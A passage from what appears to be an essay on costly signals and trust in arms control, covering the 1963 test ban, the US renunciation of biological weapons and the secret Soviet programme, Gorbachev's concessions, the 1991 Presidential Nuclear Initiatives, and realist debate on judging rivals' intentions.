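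The United States gave up something by accepting the 1963 treaty's ban on atmospheric tests. Kennedy had argued in March 1962 that research on missile defence needed such tests, and the Joint Chiefs believed that the Soviets were ahead in very powerful weapons, which are difficult to test underground. The Chiefs accepted the treaty only on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring of other countries. The United States maintained that readiness until 1993, which cost between 1.6 and 3 billion dollars in total.

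Under these conditions, the United States gave up less by halting tests, so the halt was weaker evidence of American intentions. The conditions also made the halt easier to accept, because in the stag hunt a side needs much less confidence in its rival if being cheated would do it little harm. If the Soviet Union had resumed atmospheric tests, the United States would have known almost immediately and could have resumed its own. The treaty could therefore work between governments that still distrusted each other.

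Kennedy's speech probably mattered most because it showed Soviet leaders, who already had reasons to want a limited ban, that an American president wanted one too and would defend it in public. Charness's players also cooperated far more after a message when both stood to gain by cooperating. Burr and Montford credit the secret letters and the speech together with opening the way to agreement. That seems about right, though nobody can say how much either would have achieved without the Cuban missile crisis and the Sino-Soviet split.

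### What the treaty changed

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it in Moscow, which was a large gain for public health. One study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. France and China never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980, so the treaty did not achieve Kennedy's aim of stopping the Chinese programme.

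The arms race continued through underground tests. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making these tests routine, and the Soviet Union did not suspend its own until it declared another moratorium in 1985. The treaty also included a clause, which the White House needed to win over the Senate, that let signatories withdraw if extraordinary events endangered their supreme interests.

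The treaty also did not limit how many weapons anyone could build. The American stockpile kept growing until the late 1960s and the Soviet one until the 1980s. A comprehensive ban would have slowed the development of new weapons much more, but it would have required the inspections that the two sides could not agree on.

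## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, and by the end of 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The test ban of 1963 had worked because each side could detect a nuclear explosion from outside the other's territory, but a laboratory that makes germ weapons gives off no such signal.

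### What Nixon gave up

Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, renounced incapacitating as well as lethal biological weapons. The United States would limit itself to defensive research, dispose of its stocks and support a British proposal for a treaty. Nixon hoped that other nations would follow. This was closer to Osgood's plan than Churchill's offer or Kennedy's halt had been, because Nixon explained the step and invited other nations to reciprocate without making the step depend on their doing so.

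In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living things produce. According to the declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001), the stocks included 220 pounds of anthrax and 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. The Defense Department planned to halve its biological research budget to about 10 million dollars a year and to transfer its laboratories at Fort Detrick and its factory at Pine Bluff to the health department. American and foreign journalists watched the destruction of the stocks.

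The reasons officials gave inside the government had little to do with reassuring Moscow. A month before the announcement, the staff of the president's National Security Council concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". They were unreliable and hard to control, and would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. If an enemy used them first, the United States might notice too late for a germ attack in return to achieve anything. Keeping the weapons would also do the United States political harm. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping them.

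In the same review, officials saw more use for chemical weapons, which they thought might deter an attack. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his officials thought useless, but kept the American stockpile of about 30,000 tons of chemical agents and promised only that the United States would not use them first.

Domestic politics mattered too. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review because he expected growing criticism of the programmes, and the Vietnam War was intensifying that criticism. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wanted heavy publicity to overcome public cynicism. A hostile United States could have renounced the weapons for all these reasons, so even if the Soviet government believed the announcement, it would have learned little from it about American intentions.

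The renunciation was slightly less complete than it sounded. The secret order behind it, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small store of germs and toxins in defiance of the ban, including 100 grams of anthrax.

### A treaty without inspectors

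The Soviet Union at first opposed the British draft treaty, which dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, but changed its mind in 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the Americans and Soviets then removed two important parts of the draft: a ban on research and provisions for inspecting sites. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention prohibited countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring the weapons. Countries began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

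The Soviet Union formally accepted the same restraint as the United States when it became one of more than 100 countries to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. Osgood would have hoped for this response to Nixon's renunciation, but the Soviet Union made no concession that anyone could verify. Around the end of 1971, a few months before it signed, its Central Committee had approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme.

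### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk accident

The Soviet programme began in 1928, so the Americans' decision did not create it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a scientist who said that the programme was making so little progress in the late 1960s that military commanders considered closing it. The expansion was meant to revive the programme with genetic engineering, then a new technique that could make germs deadlier or resistant to antibiotics.

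Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise but reported to a directorate of the military's General Staff. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar figure, with five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. At least seven or eight factories were ready for wartime use and together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them.

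Outsiders' best early evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program came from an anthrax epidemic in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* puts the death toll at 68. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence agencies went back over satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound in the city.

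The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Assessment* found a high probability that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme at the Sverdlovsk site. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them. Proof of the cause came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the compound. Animals had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak.

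Defectors revealed the programme's full size. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main research institutes, fled to Britain in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Another senior scientist defected in 1992. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the treaty, and that the work had gone on until March 1992.

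### Disbelief, deception or opportunity

Soviet leaders may have expanded their programme because they didn't believe Nixon. They had some reason to doubt him. In 1964 the retired head of the American programme had said that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but five years later the Americans were calling such weapons useless. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories in August 1972, their conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and he complained that his visit had been superficial.

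Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who co-wrote a history of the Soviet programme, that they all had to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. The story that circulated was that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies, which was close to what the Soviet Union was doing with Biopreparat. Some of the scientists found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas believes that senior intelligence officers, who saw the raw reports, knew that the American programme had ended but did not necessarily tell the officials below them.

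The Americans also gave Moscow false grounds for doubt. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. This contradicted the president's promise, and the White House did not know about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Osgood had warned against unapproved acts of this kind.

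It is uncertain how much harm the deception did. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their book of that year, suggested it may have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that it had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty, citing interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and managers of the programme. He also noted that the Central Committee papers never mention it, but this is weak evidence because those papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the messages.

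Finally, the leaders who mattered may have believed Nixon, or not much cared whether he was sincere, and seen an opportunity. A country with the only advanced biological weapons could surprise enemies who had prepared no defence. One of the six factors Zilinskas lists behind the decision is that the programme had a good chance of staying secret. He also quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would take Western credits and technology for a while but continue "massive military programs".

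Other factors on the list concern Soviet institutions more than American ones. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because until 1964 the state had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up and knew the military had it. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

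Nixon's announcement may have briefly helped those officers, since the Americans had just reached the same conclusion. Smirnov probably answered them by claiming that the Americans had lied, which was hard to disprove. If so, people who wanted the programme for their own reasons benefited from disbelief in the American announcement.

Historians cannot use the archives to decide between these explanations, because every Soviet document on the original decision remains secret. Later papers prove that the leadership knowingly deceived other governments. In November 1986, the Politburo began discussing a plan to destroy the stocks but keep the rest of the programme. That fits opportunism better than fear, although the leaders of 1986 may have inherited a programme that others had started out of fear. On present evidence, ambition at home and the chance of an undetected advantage explain the original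 decision best. Some of the people who carried it out really did disbelieve the American renunciation. The case that American deception caused the expansion is the weakest of the three.

### Why the promise was easy to betray

The United States could show journalists the destruction of its stocks, but it could not show that it had no others. The destruction also revealed little about whether work was continuing elsewhere, so it could not build trust in the way Kydd described. A government trying to prove it had no hidden AI programme would face much the same problem.

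Biological research made the problem worse because peaceful and military work look so alike. Scientists have to grow anthrax to develop a vaccine against it, and defensive research may require them to study how an attacker would spread it. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry making drugs and food supplements from microbes, which gave Biopreparat a plausible cover. The National Security Council's staff had written in 1969 that almost any industrial country could produce biological weapons and that intelligence about them was necessarily very limited. Nixon's *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) nevertheless relied on American intelligence to guard against surprise.

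Inspections might have exposed some of the Soviet sites, or at least made the programme riskier and more expensive to hide. They could still have failed, since a plant built to produce weapons in wartime can make medicines until it is ordered to switch.

### What the United States gained anyway

A government that gives up a weapon it considers useless loses little if its rival cheats. If restraint in Aumann's stag hunt paid 7 instead of 0 when the rival cheated, it would be the better choice as long as there was any chance that the rival would also show restraint. Nixon's officials saw the choice roughly this way. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and biological weapons would have added little to that deterrent.

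The treaty also made the Soviet weapons less useful, because Moscow could not threaten or deter anyone with an arsenal it denied having. When Pasechnik defected, the United States and Britain could demand that the Soviet Union comply with a treaty it had signed. American and European aid later helped convert the Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work, and Western visitors could confirm the change. Russia also agreed in September 1992 to open the defence ministry's laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to denying that the offensive programme had ever existed.

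Ending the American programme may also have slowed the Soviet one slightly, because after 1969 there were no new American weapons to copy. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in American work before 1969, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design that Washington had declassified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

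But the United States and its allies faced a danger of unknown size for almost two decades. Soviet bombers could not have carried biological weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, but they could have reached Europe, where NATO countries were poorly prepared for such an attack. Those countries lacked vaccines, treatments and ways of detecting an attack, and an American stock of anthrax would not have provided any of these.

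## Soviet concessions and mutual withdrawals, 1985–1991

Between 1985 and 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made steadily larger concessions to the West. American officials dismissed the first ones as propaganda and took years to change their minds. Their doubts were partly justified, since Gorbachev was still running the secret biological weapons programme and later denied that it existed. In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet governments withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons within months, without a treaty.

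### The test moratorium and the INF treaty

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and it lasted almost 19 months. Osgood had recommended this kind of persistence.

The Reagan administration called the Soviet halt to nuclear testing propaganda. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, while the Americans had new warheads to develop and wanted tests for their missile defence research. A hostile Soviet Union could therefore have made the same offer. In 1986 the Soviets let American scientists set up seismometers near their main test site, which made the halt easier to check but no greater a sacrifice. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a study of how American leaders judged Soviet signals, reports the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's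 finding that nobody in the administration at that time thought Soviet intentions were benign.

Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. To get the treaty, Gorbachev had dropped his demands for limits on American missile defences and on British and French nuclear weapons.

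Gorbachev gave up less in the INF Treaty than the missile counts suggest. American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, whereas the Soviet missiles mainly threatened America's allies. Western critics also complained that the treaty removed weapons that deterred the Soviet Union from using its advantage in tanks and troops in Europe. A Soviet government that hoped to dominate Western Europe might have signed for that reason.

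The 1987 INF Treaty was the first to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors on American soil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). Khrushchev had refused more than three inspections a year, but Gorbachev let inspectors into missile bases and allowed a permanent team at the gates of a missile factory. A government that planned to cheat would have found these inspections risky and been less willing to accept them.

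Gorbachev was also releasing dissidents, easing emigration and loosening censorship. The United States could not exploit these reforms militarily, so he could make them even if he trusted Reagan very little. They gave Western governments some evidence about him before he took larger military risks.

In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. But American intelligence agencies judged in an estimate of 1 December 1988, quoted by Bowen, that Gorbachev's reforms had not yet changed "the basic elements of Soviet defense policy and practice".

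### Leaving Afghanistan

The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and kept about 100,000 troops there. It agreed in April 1988 to withdraw, and the last troops left on 15 February 1989.

American intelligence agencies concluded in March 1988 that the Soviet decision to withdraw from Afghanistan was firm. In the CIA's *USSR* (1988), they put the chance of a delay or reversal at perhaps less than one in five. They also expected the communist government in Kabul to fall soon after the troops left, or even before. They thought Moscow was knowingly accepting a defeat that would make its other clients question its resolve.

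But a hostile government might also abandon a war it was losing. The United States pulled its troops out of Vietnam in 1973 without giving up its rivalry with the Soviet Union. The intelligence agencies thought Gorbachev was leaving Afghanistan because the war was obstructing his plans at home and abroad and he saw little prospect of a viable client government there.

The Soviet Union did not give up its influence in Afghanistan when its soldiers left. In November 1989, US intelligence agencies reported that Moscow was sending the Kabul government massive military supplies, and they now expected that government to survive for at least another year. The withdrawal had shown that Moscow would no longer fight for this client with its own army, but it gave less evidence of whether Moscow still wanted such clients.

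### The speech at the United Nations

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev promised to unilaterally cut the Soviet armed forces, which had about five million members, by 500,000. In the same speech he announced which forces he would withdraw from Eastern Europe (Gorbachev 1988, *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*).

| | Total promised cut | Part from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary |
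|---|---|---|
| Troops | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Tank divisions | Not specified | 6 |

The 50,000 troops were only about a tenth of the Soviet forces in those countries. But the six tank divisions were more than 40% of those in the region, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw units trained for assault landings and river crossings. So the cuts fell heavily on the forces the Soviet Union would have needed for a sudden attack on Western Europe.

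Three weeks before Gorbachev's speech, American intelligence agencies had predicted that the Soviets would prefer to negotiate mutual cuts with NATO, because this would preserve the military balance. They thought Moscow might withdraw some troops from Eastern Europe for political effect, but did not foresee cuts as large as those he announced. Douglas MacEachin, who headed the CIA's Soviet analysis, was testifying to a Senate committee as Gorbachev spoke. He said that if his office had predicted a week earlier that the Soviets would cut 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy".

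The analysts' mistake is useful evidence of what the speech revealed, because they had worked out what a calculating rival would do and Gorbachev made a move that gained the Soviet Union less.

Gorbachev also took a risk at home, where senior officers opposed the cuts. The National Security Archive (2018) recounts that he told the full Politburo in November that the cuts would be unilateral, but never gave it the numbers. He also told the Politburo that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much as the United States on the military, and that publishing this would ruin his new foreign policy. Western governments therefore had to judge his sincerity while he hid the level of Soviet military spending from them.

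Opinion in Washington was divided. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the speech made Soviet claims of a defensive policy more believable. Fred Iklé, a former senior defence official, replied, "This is a speech." He pointed out that the Soviets would lose almost nothing if they cut only their worst-trained troops and oldest tanks. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation suggested that a shortage of recruits was making it hard to keep the army at its existing size, and asked whether the cuts would remove combat troops or construction brigades.

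Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, met Gorbachev in New York on the day of the speech and said he would need some time to review the issues. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote in a memoir that Gorbachev had created an atmosphere of optimism "with a largely rhetorical flourish". Scowcroft feared that the Soviets would use the good feeling from an early summit to weaken Western resolve. He had some reason to fear this, because on the day of the speech Italy's defence minister complained to an American envoy that parliaments were becoming reluctant to pay for defence as the threat seemed to shrink, a result that a hostile Soviet Union would have welcomed.

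In April 1989 American intelligence analysts still disagreed about what Gorbachev wanted. The National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Toward the West* (1989) reported that some saw his policies as largely tactical, a way to get breathing space while the economy recovered. Others thought he was rethinking Soviet interests and ideology. They agreed that the signs to watch for over the next two or three years were real liberalization in Eastern Europe, full implementation of the promised cuts, and a substantial shift of defence factories to civilian production.

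A directive Bush issued that September called for changes in the Soviet armed forces that Moscow could reverse only at great economic and political cost. In Martin's terms, Bush was asking for a commitment as well as a signal, because he had to worry about what Gorbachev's successors might do.

Bush had begun to respond before he was convinced. In May 1989 Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut in short-range nuclear forces and won a good deal of favourable publicity. Later that month Bush proposed cuts in both alliances' conventional arms and in the number of American and Soviet troops in Europe. Osgood had expected public opinion to put this kind of pressure on a reluctant rival.

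By October 1989 the Soviets had withdrawn about half of the units and equipment they had promised to remove from Eastern Europe. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) concluded that the withdrawal was real and would reduce the fighting ability of the forces that remained. But the Soviets were also adding artillery to those forces, with some battalions growing from 18 guns to 24, and had not been entirely open about it. The analysts expected a smaller army organised mainly for defence but still capable of limited attacks. They did not expect Moscow to risk its larger aims for a military advantage that the West would almost certainly discover quickly.

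### Eastern Europe in 1989

Gorbachev met the first of the analysts' three tests within months. In June 1989 the opposition movement Solidarity won almost every seat it was allowed to contest in Poland's parliament, and by September it was leading the government. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and on 9 November East Germany opened the Berlin Wall. The Soviet Union had used force against reformers in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but this time it kept its several hundred thousand troops in the region in their barracks.

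Gorbachev's costliest signal was his refusal to use force to keep Eastern Europe's communist governments in power. A Soviet leadership that wanted only a pause before resuming the contest would have had strong reasons to keep the region as a buffer against invasion and a base for attacking the West. Once democratic governments had taken over, Moscow could regain control only by force. Western leaders could also watch the restraint continue through months of crises.

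Bush met Gorbachev again at Malta in December, and Bowen dates the change in Bush's assessment of Soviet intentions to this meeting. However, the Wall had opened only three weeks earlier, so the effect of the conversation is hard to separate from that of events in Eastern Europe.

Even then, American leaders may not have been sure of Gorbachev, but cooperation did not require certainty. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on Soviet-American relations from 1985 to 1990, examines whether either side came to trust the other or remained uncertain.

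### Weakness, pressure and personal trust

Kydd attributed this reconciliation to Gorbachev's costly signals. If he was right, American trust should have grown as Soviet concessions became riskier, and the American response broadly fits that pattern. Washington dismissed the test moratorium, responded more warmly to the INF treaty, and changed its policy most after the withdrawals of 1989 and the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe.

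But the Soviet Union was in economic trouble, so its concessions may have shown only what it could no longer afford. The intelligence estimate of April 1989 listed economic and social decay, and a widening technological gap with the West, among the causes of Gorbachev's policy. It also found that Soviet defence spending had so far increased under his leadership, which is a reason to doubt that a lack of money left him no choice. Earlier Soviet leaders also faced a weakening economy, yet they walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1983.

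Reagan's supporters gave more credit to American pressure, particularly his military build-up and missile defence programme. This explanation fits the INF treaty best, since the treaty gave Gorbachev the removal of American missiles that the United States had begun deploying in 1983. It fits the cuts of 1988 less well, because he asked for nothing in return. American analysts concluded the following spring that he would continue on the same course whether or not the West reciprocated.

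Reagan and Gorbachev also met at four major summits in four years and came to like each other. In a volume on the INF treaty edited by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, the historian Bernd Greiner argues that trust between the two men made the treaty possible. Trust mattered on the Soviet side too, because Gorbachev was opening secret missile sites to American inspectors. But that trust did not automatically extend to other people. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president throughout these meetings, still paused relations when he took office.

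Combining these explanations is easier than choosing one. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a motive to reduce the rivalry, and American weapons gave him something to bargain for, but neither fully explains why he made cuts that his rivals had thought were against his interests. His own ideas probably did most to shape the concessions, and their form made them informative.

#### Can a forced concession reveal intentions?

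A concession made from weakness can still be informative, but less so than one made from strength. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is trustworthy. If the rival is prosperous, a trustworthy government might make a large troop cut 50% of the time and a hostile one only 5% of the time. Seeing the cut should raise the observer's trust from 30% to 81%. If the rival's economy is failing, a trustworthy government might make the cut 90% of the time and a hostile one 60% of the time. Seeing it should raise the observer's trust only to 39%.

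An observer can learn more from how a weak government saves money than from its need to save. A hostile Soviet Union could have disbanded construction brigades and units far from NATO, or held back its cuts until NATO agreed to make some too. Gorbachev instead gave up tank divisions near the front without waiting for NATO. Economic decline explains why he needed savings better than it explains why he chose to make them this way.

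In May 1956 Khrushchev announced a reduction of 1.2 million troops, more than twice as large as Gorbachev's later cut, but Bowen found that American officials took it for a manoeuvre. They did not know how large the Soviet army had been before the cut. President Eisenhower thought the Soviets were only copying his own shift from troops to nuclear weapons, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought they needed the men for farms and factories. That November, Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary.

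A state that makes concessions because it is weak may reverse them when it recovers. Analysts who suspected that the Soviet Union was seeking a breathing space worried about this, and more evidence that Gorbachev was sincere at the time could not have reassured them. The loss of Eastern Europe did more to address their worry, because even a stronger Soviet Union could not easily have reversed it.

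Bowen emphasises a different kind of cost. He argues that American leaders believed Gorbachev was sincere in 1988 because he was risking his position by defying his generals. For the same reason, they feared that somebody might overthrow him and reverse his policies. Taking political risks can therefore make a leader's signals more credible but his promises less reliable. The fear was reasonable, since in August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB helped lead a coup against Gorbachev, which failed after three days.

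The National Security Archive is harsher on Bush, arguing that his caution lost at least a year of arms reductions. Soviet documents indicate that Gorbachev was ready to go further in early 1989. But Bush could not see those documents, and Gorbachev was concealing Soviet military spending and biological weapons. The delay still did harm, because Gorbachev was steadily losing the power to carry out what he offered.

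### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

After the failed coup, the Soviet Union began to break apart. It had many thousands of tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea), and some were in republics that were declaring independence. American leaders now worried less that Gorbachev would attack than that his government would lose control of its warheads.

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. He also took the country's strategic bombers off alert. He invited a Soviet reply but did not make these steps depend on one. Gorbachev answered with his own pledges eight days later, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, added to them in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved. Together the American, Soviet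 and Russian pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The table gives their main terms, drawn largely from the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* and the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2022).

| Tactical weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
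| Artillery shells and short-range ground-launched missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all | Repeats the pledge |
| Weapons on ships and attack submarines | Remove them in normal circumstances | Remove them and destroy some | Destroy a third |
| Warheads for anti-aircraft missiles | No pledge | Store them and destroy some | Destroy half |
| Weapons for aircraft | Remove those of land-based naval aircraft | Store the air force's if the United States does too | Destroy half, and store the rest if the United States reciprocates |

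The United States destroyed about 2,150 warheads for ground-launched weapons and took about 500 off its ships. The Soviet cuts were potentially much larger. In November 1991 the CIA and other agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would destroy or put into central storage almost three quarters of its tactical warheads if it carried out Gorbachev's unilateral pledges.

Bidgood sees Bush's approach as an example of GRIT, and it does resemble Osgood's plan. Bush explained his steps publicly, promised to take them whatever Moscow did, and left Gorbachev free to choose his response. But Osgood wanted the first steps to be small, and Bush took a large one. He could do so safely because the weapons had lost most of their purpose. American nuclear artillery in Germany had a range of only a few tens of kilometres, and since East Germany no longer existed, it could not be used against a Soviet army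 advancing from there.

A hostile United States might well have given up such weapons too, so the announcement was weak evidence of American intentions. But it gave Gorbachev grounds for ordering his own army to collect its warheads, since he could present the order as part of a mutual reduction. He was also eager to act. The intelligence agencies thought his quick reply showed how much Soviet officials cared about nuclear security, and noted that his pledges would remove most of the tactical warheads outside Russia.

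### Why speed mattered

A treaty would almost certainly have come too late. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1982 and did not sign it until July 1991. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, 81 days after he answered Bush.

Formal talks could also have given the Soviet republics a reason to demand a part in the decision. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had begun to want more say over nuclear weapons, and each could have kept its warheads to bargain with. American analysts expected Moscow to keep further negotiations quiet to avoid encouraging the republics' leaders to take part.

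Russia had brought the tactical warheads home from the other republics by May 1992. Bargaining over the long-range weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus took several years, and the last of these weapons did not reach Russia until November 1996. This difference supports Bush's decision to act without waiting for a treaty, although the comparison is imperfect because tactical warheads are easier to move and their withdrawal had begun before 1991.

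Bush achieved this speed partly by consulting almost nobody. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, Bush telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, along with Gorbachev and Yeltsin, shortly before his speech to ask for their reactions, but left no time for detailed discussion. The French and German leaders welcomed the plan without reservation. West Germany had resented being consulted so little in 1963, but by 1991 many Germans were glad to see short-range nuclear weapons leave their country.

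### What informality cost

The initiatives removed thousands of weapons, according to *Unfinished Business* (Klotz, Koch and Miller, 2011). Nobody knows exactly how many were removed on the Russian side, because the two governments never exchanged figures for their stocks and so had no agreed baseline for measuring the cuts. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, describes the pledges as politically rather than legally binding and impossible to verify.

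Russia reported in 2000 that it had carried out much of what Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised. It said it had taken tactical nuclear weapons off its ships, destroyed a third of its naval warheads and half of its anti-aircraft warheads, and nearly finished destroying those for artillery and short-range missiles. American officials later said that Russia had not fully met its pledges on ground-launched weapons. Without inspections, outsiders could not settle the matter. Most estimates now put the Russian stock at 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, far fewer than in 1991 but many more than the United States has.

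The INF treaty also failed in the end. Its inspections expired in 2001, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Although the two sides disagreed about the facts, the treaty had set a range limit against which to judge the missile. The 1991 pledges were looser, because Bush had promised to keep tactical weapons off ships only in normal circumstances and neither side had to give notice before changing its policy. In 2023 Russia announced that it was putting tactical nuclear weapons back in Belarus, and the US Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy.

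## Why some signals are believed and others are not

A costly and honest signal can still fail, because the rival has to notice it, interpret it and decide how much to rely on it. Some political scientists think a prudent government should never rely on such signals. Others think governments could learn a lot from them but often misread them.

### The case for assuming the worst

John Mearsheimer and other offensive realists start from the fact that no higher authority protects states from one another. In Yoder and Haynes's summary, these realists argue that a state unsure of a rival's intentions must act as if the rival were hostile, however unlikely hostility is. States may still cooperate when it suits them, but only for a time and never out of real trust.

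The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015) that states' intentions are hard to discover. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Outsiders therefore have to infer a state's plans from its character or its conduct, and Rosato doubts that either is a good guide.

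Scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even a state that wants only security may try to get it by eliminating a rival.

Rosato argues that great powers seldom make large arms cuts, because cuts would leave them vulnerable and might look like a lack of resolve. Buying only defensive weapons could show peaceful aims if states could tell which weapons were defensive, but at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they could not. He also thinks joining the League of Nations or the United Nations proved little about a state's intentions, since neither made members explicitly renounce force or allowed penalties for breaking the rules.

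Yoder, who is more hopeful about reassurance, sees a further problem with defensive weapons as a signal. When they are the most efficient way to stay safe, an honest state loses nothing by buying only defensive weapons, but many hostile states would do the same. When offensive weapons are more efficient, buying only defensive ones reveals more about a state's intentions but leaves an honest state less secure.

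An aggressive state may pretend to be harmless so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may pretend to be aggressive to deter attack. Even if a government knew a rival's present plans perfectly, new leaders or circumstances could change them. Rosato concluded that intense competition between the United States and China was virtually inevitable if China kept rising.

### The cost of needless hostility

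Critics such as Charles Glaser accept that a state cannot be certain of a rival's intentions but deny that it should therefore assume the worst. They argue that trying to cooperate may be less risky than hostile measures that are sure to start a spiral with a rival that may be peaceful. Glaser and Kydd were among those who replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015).

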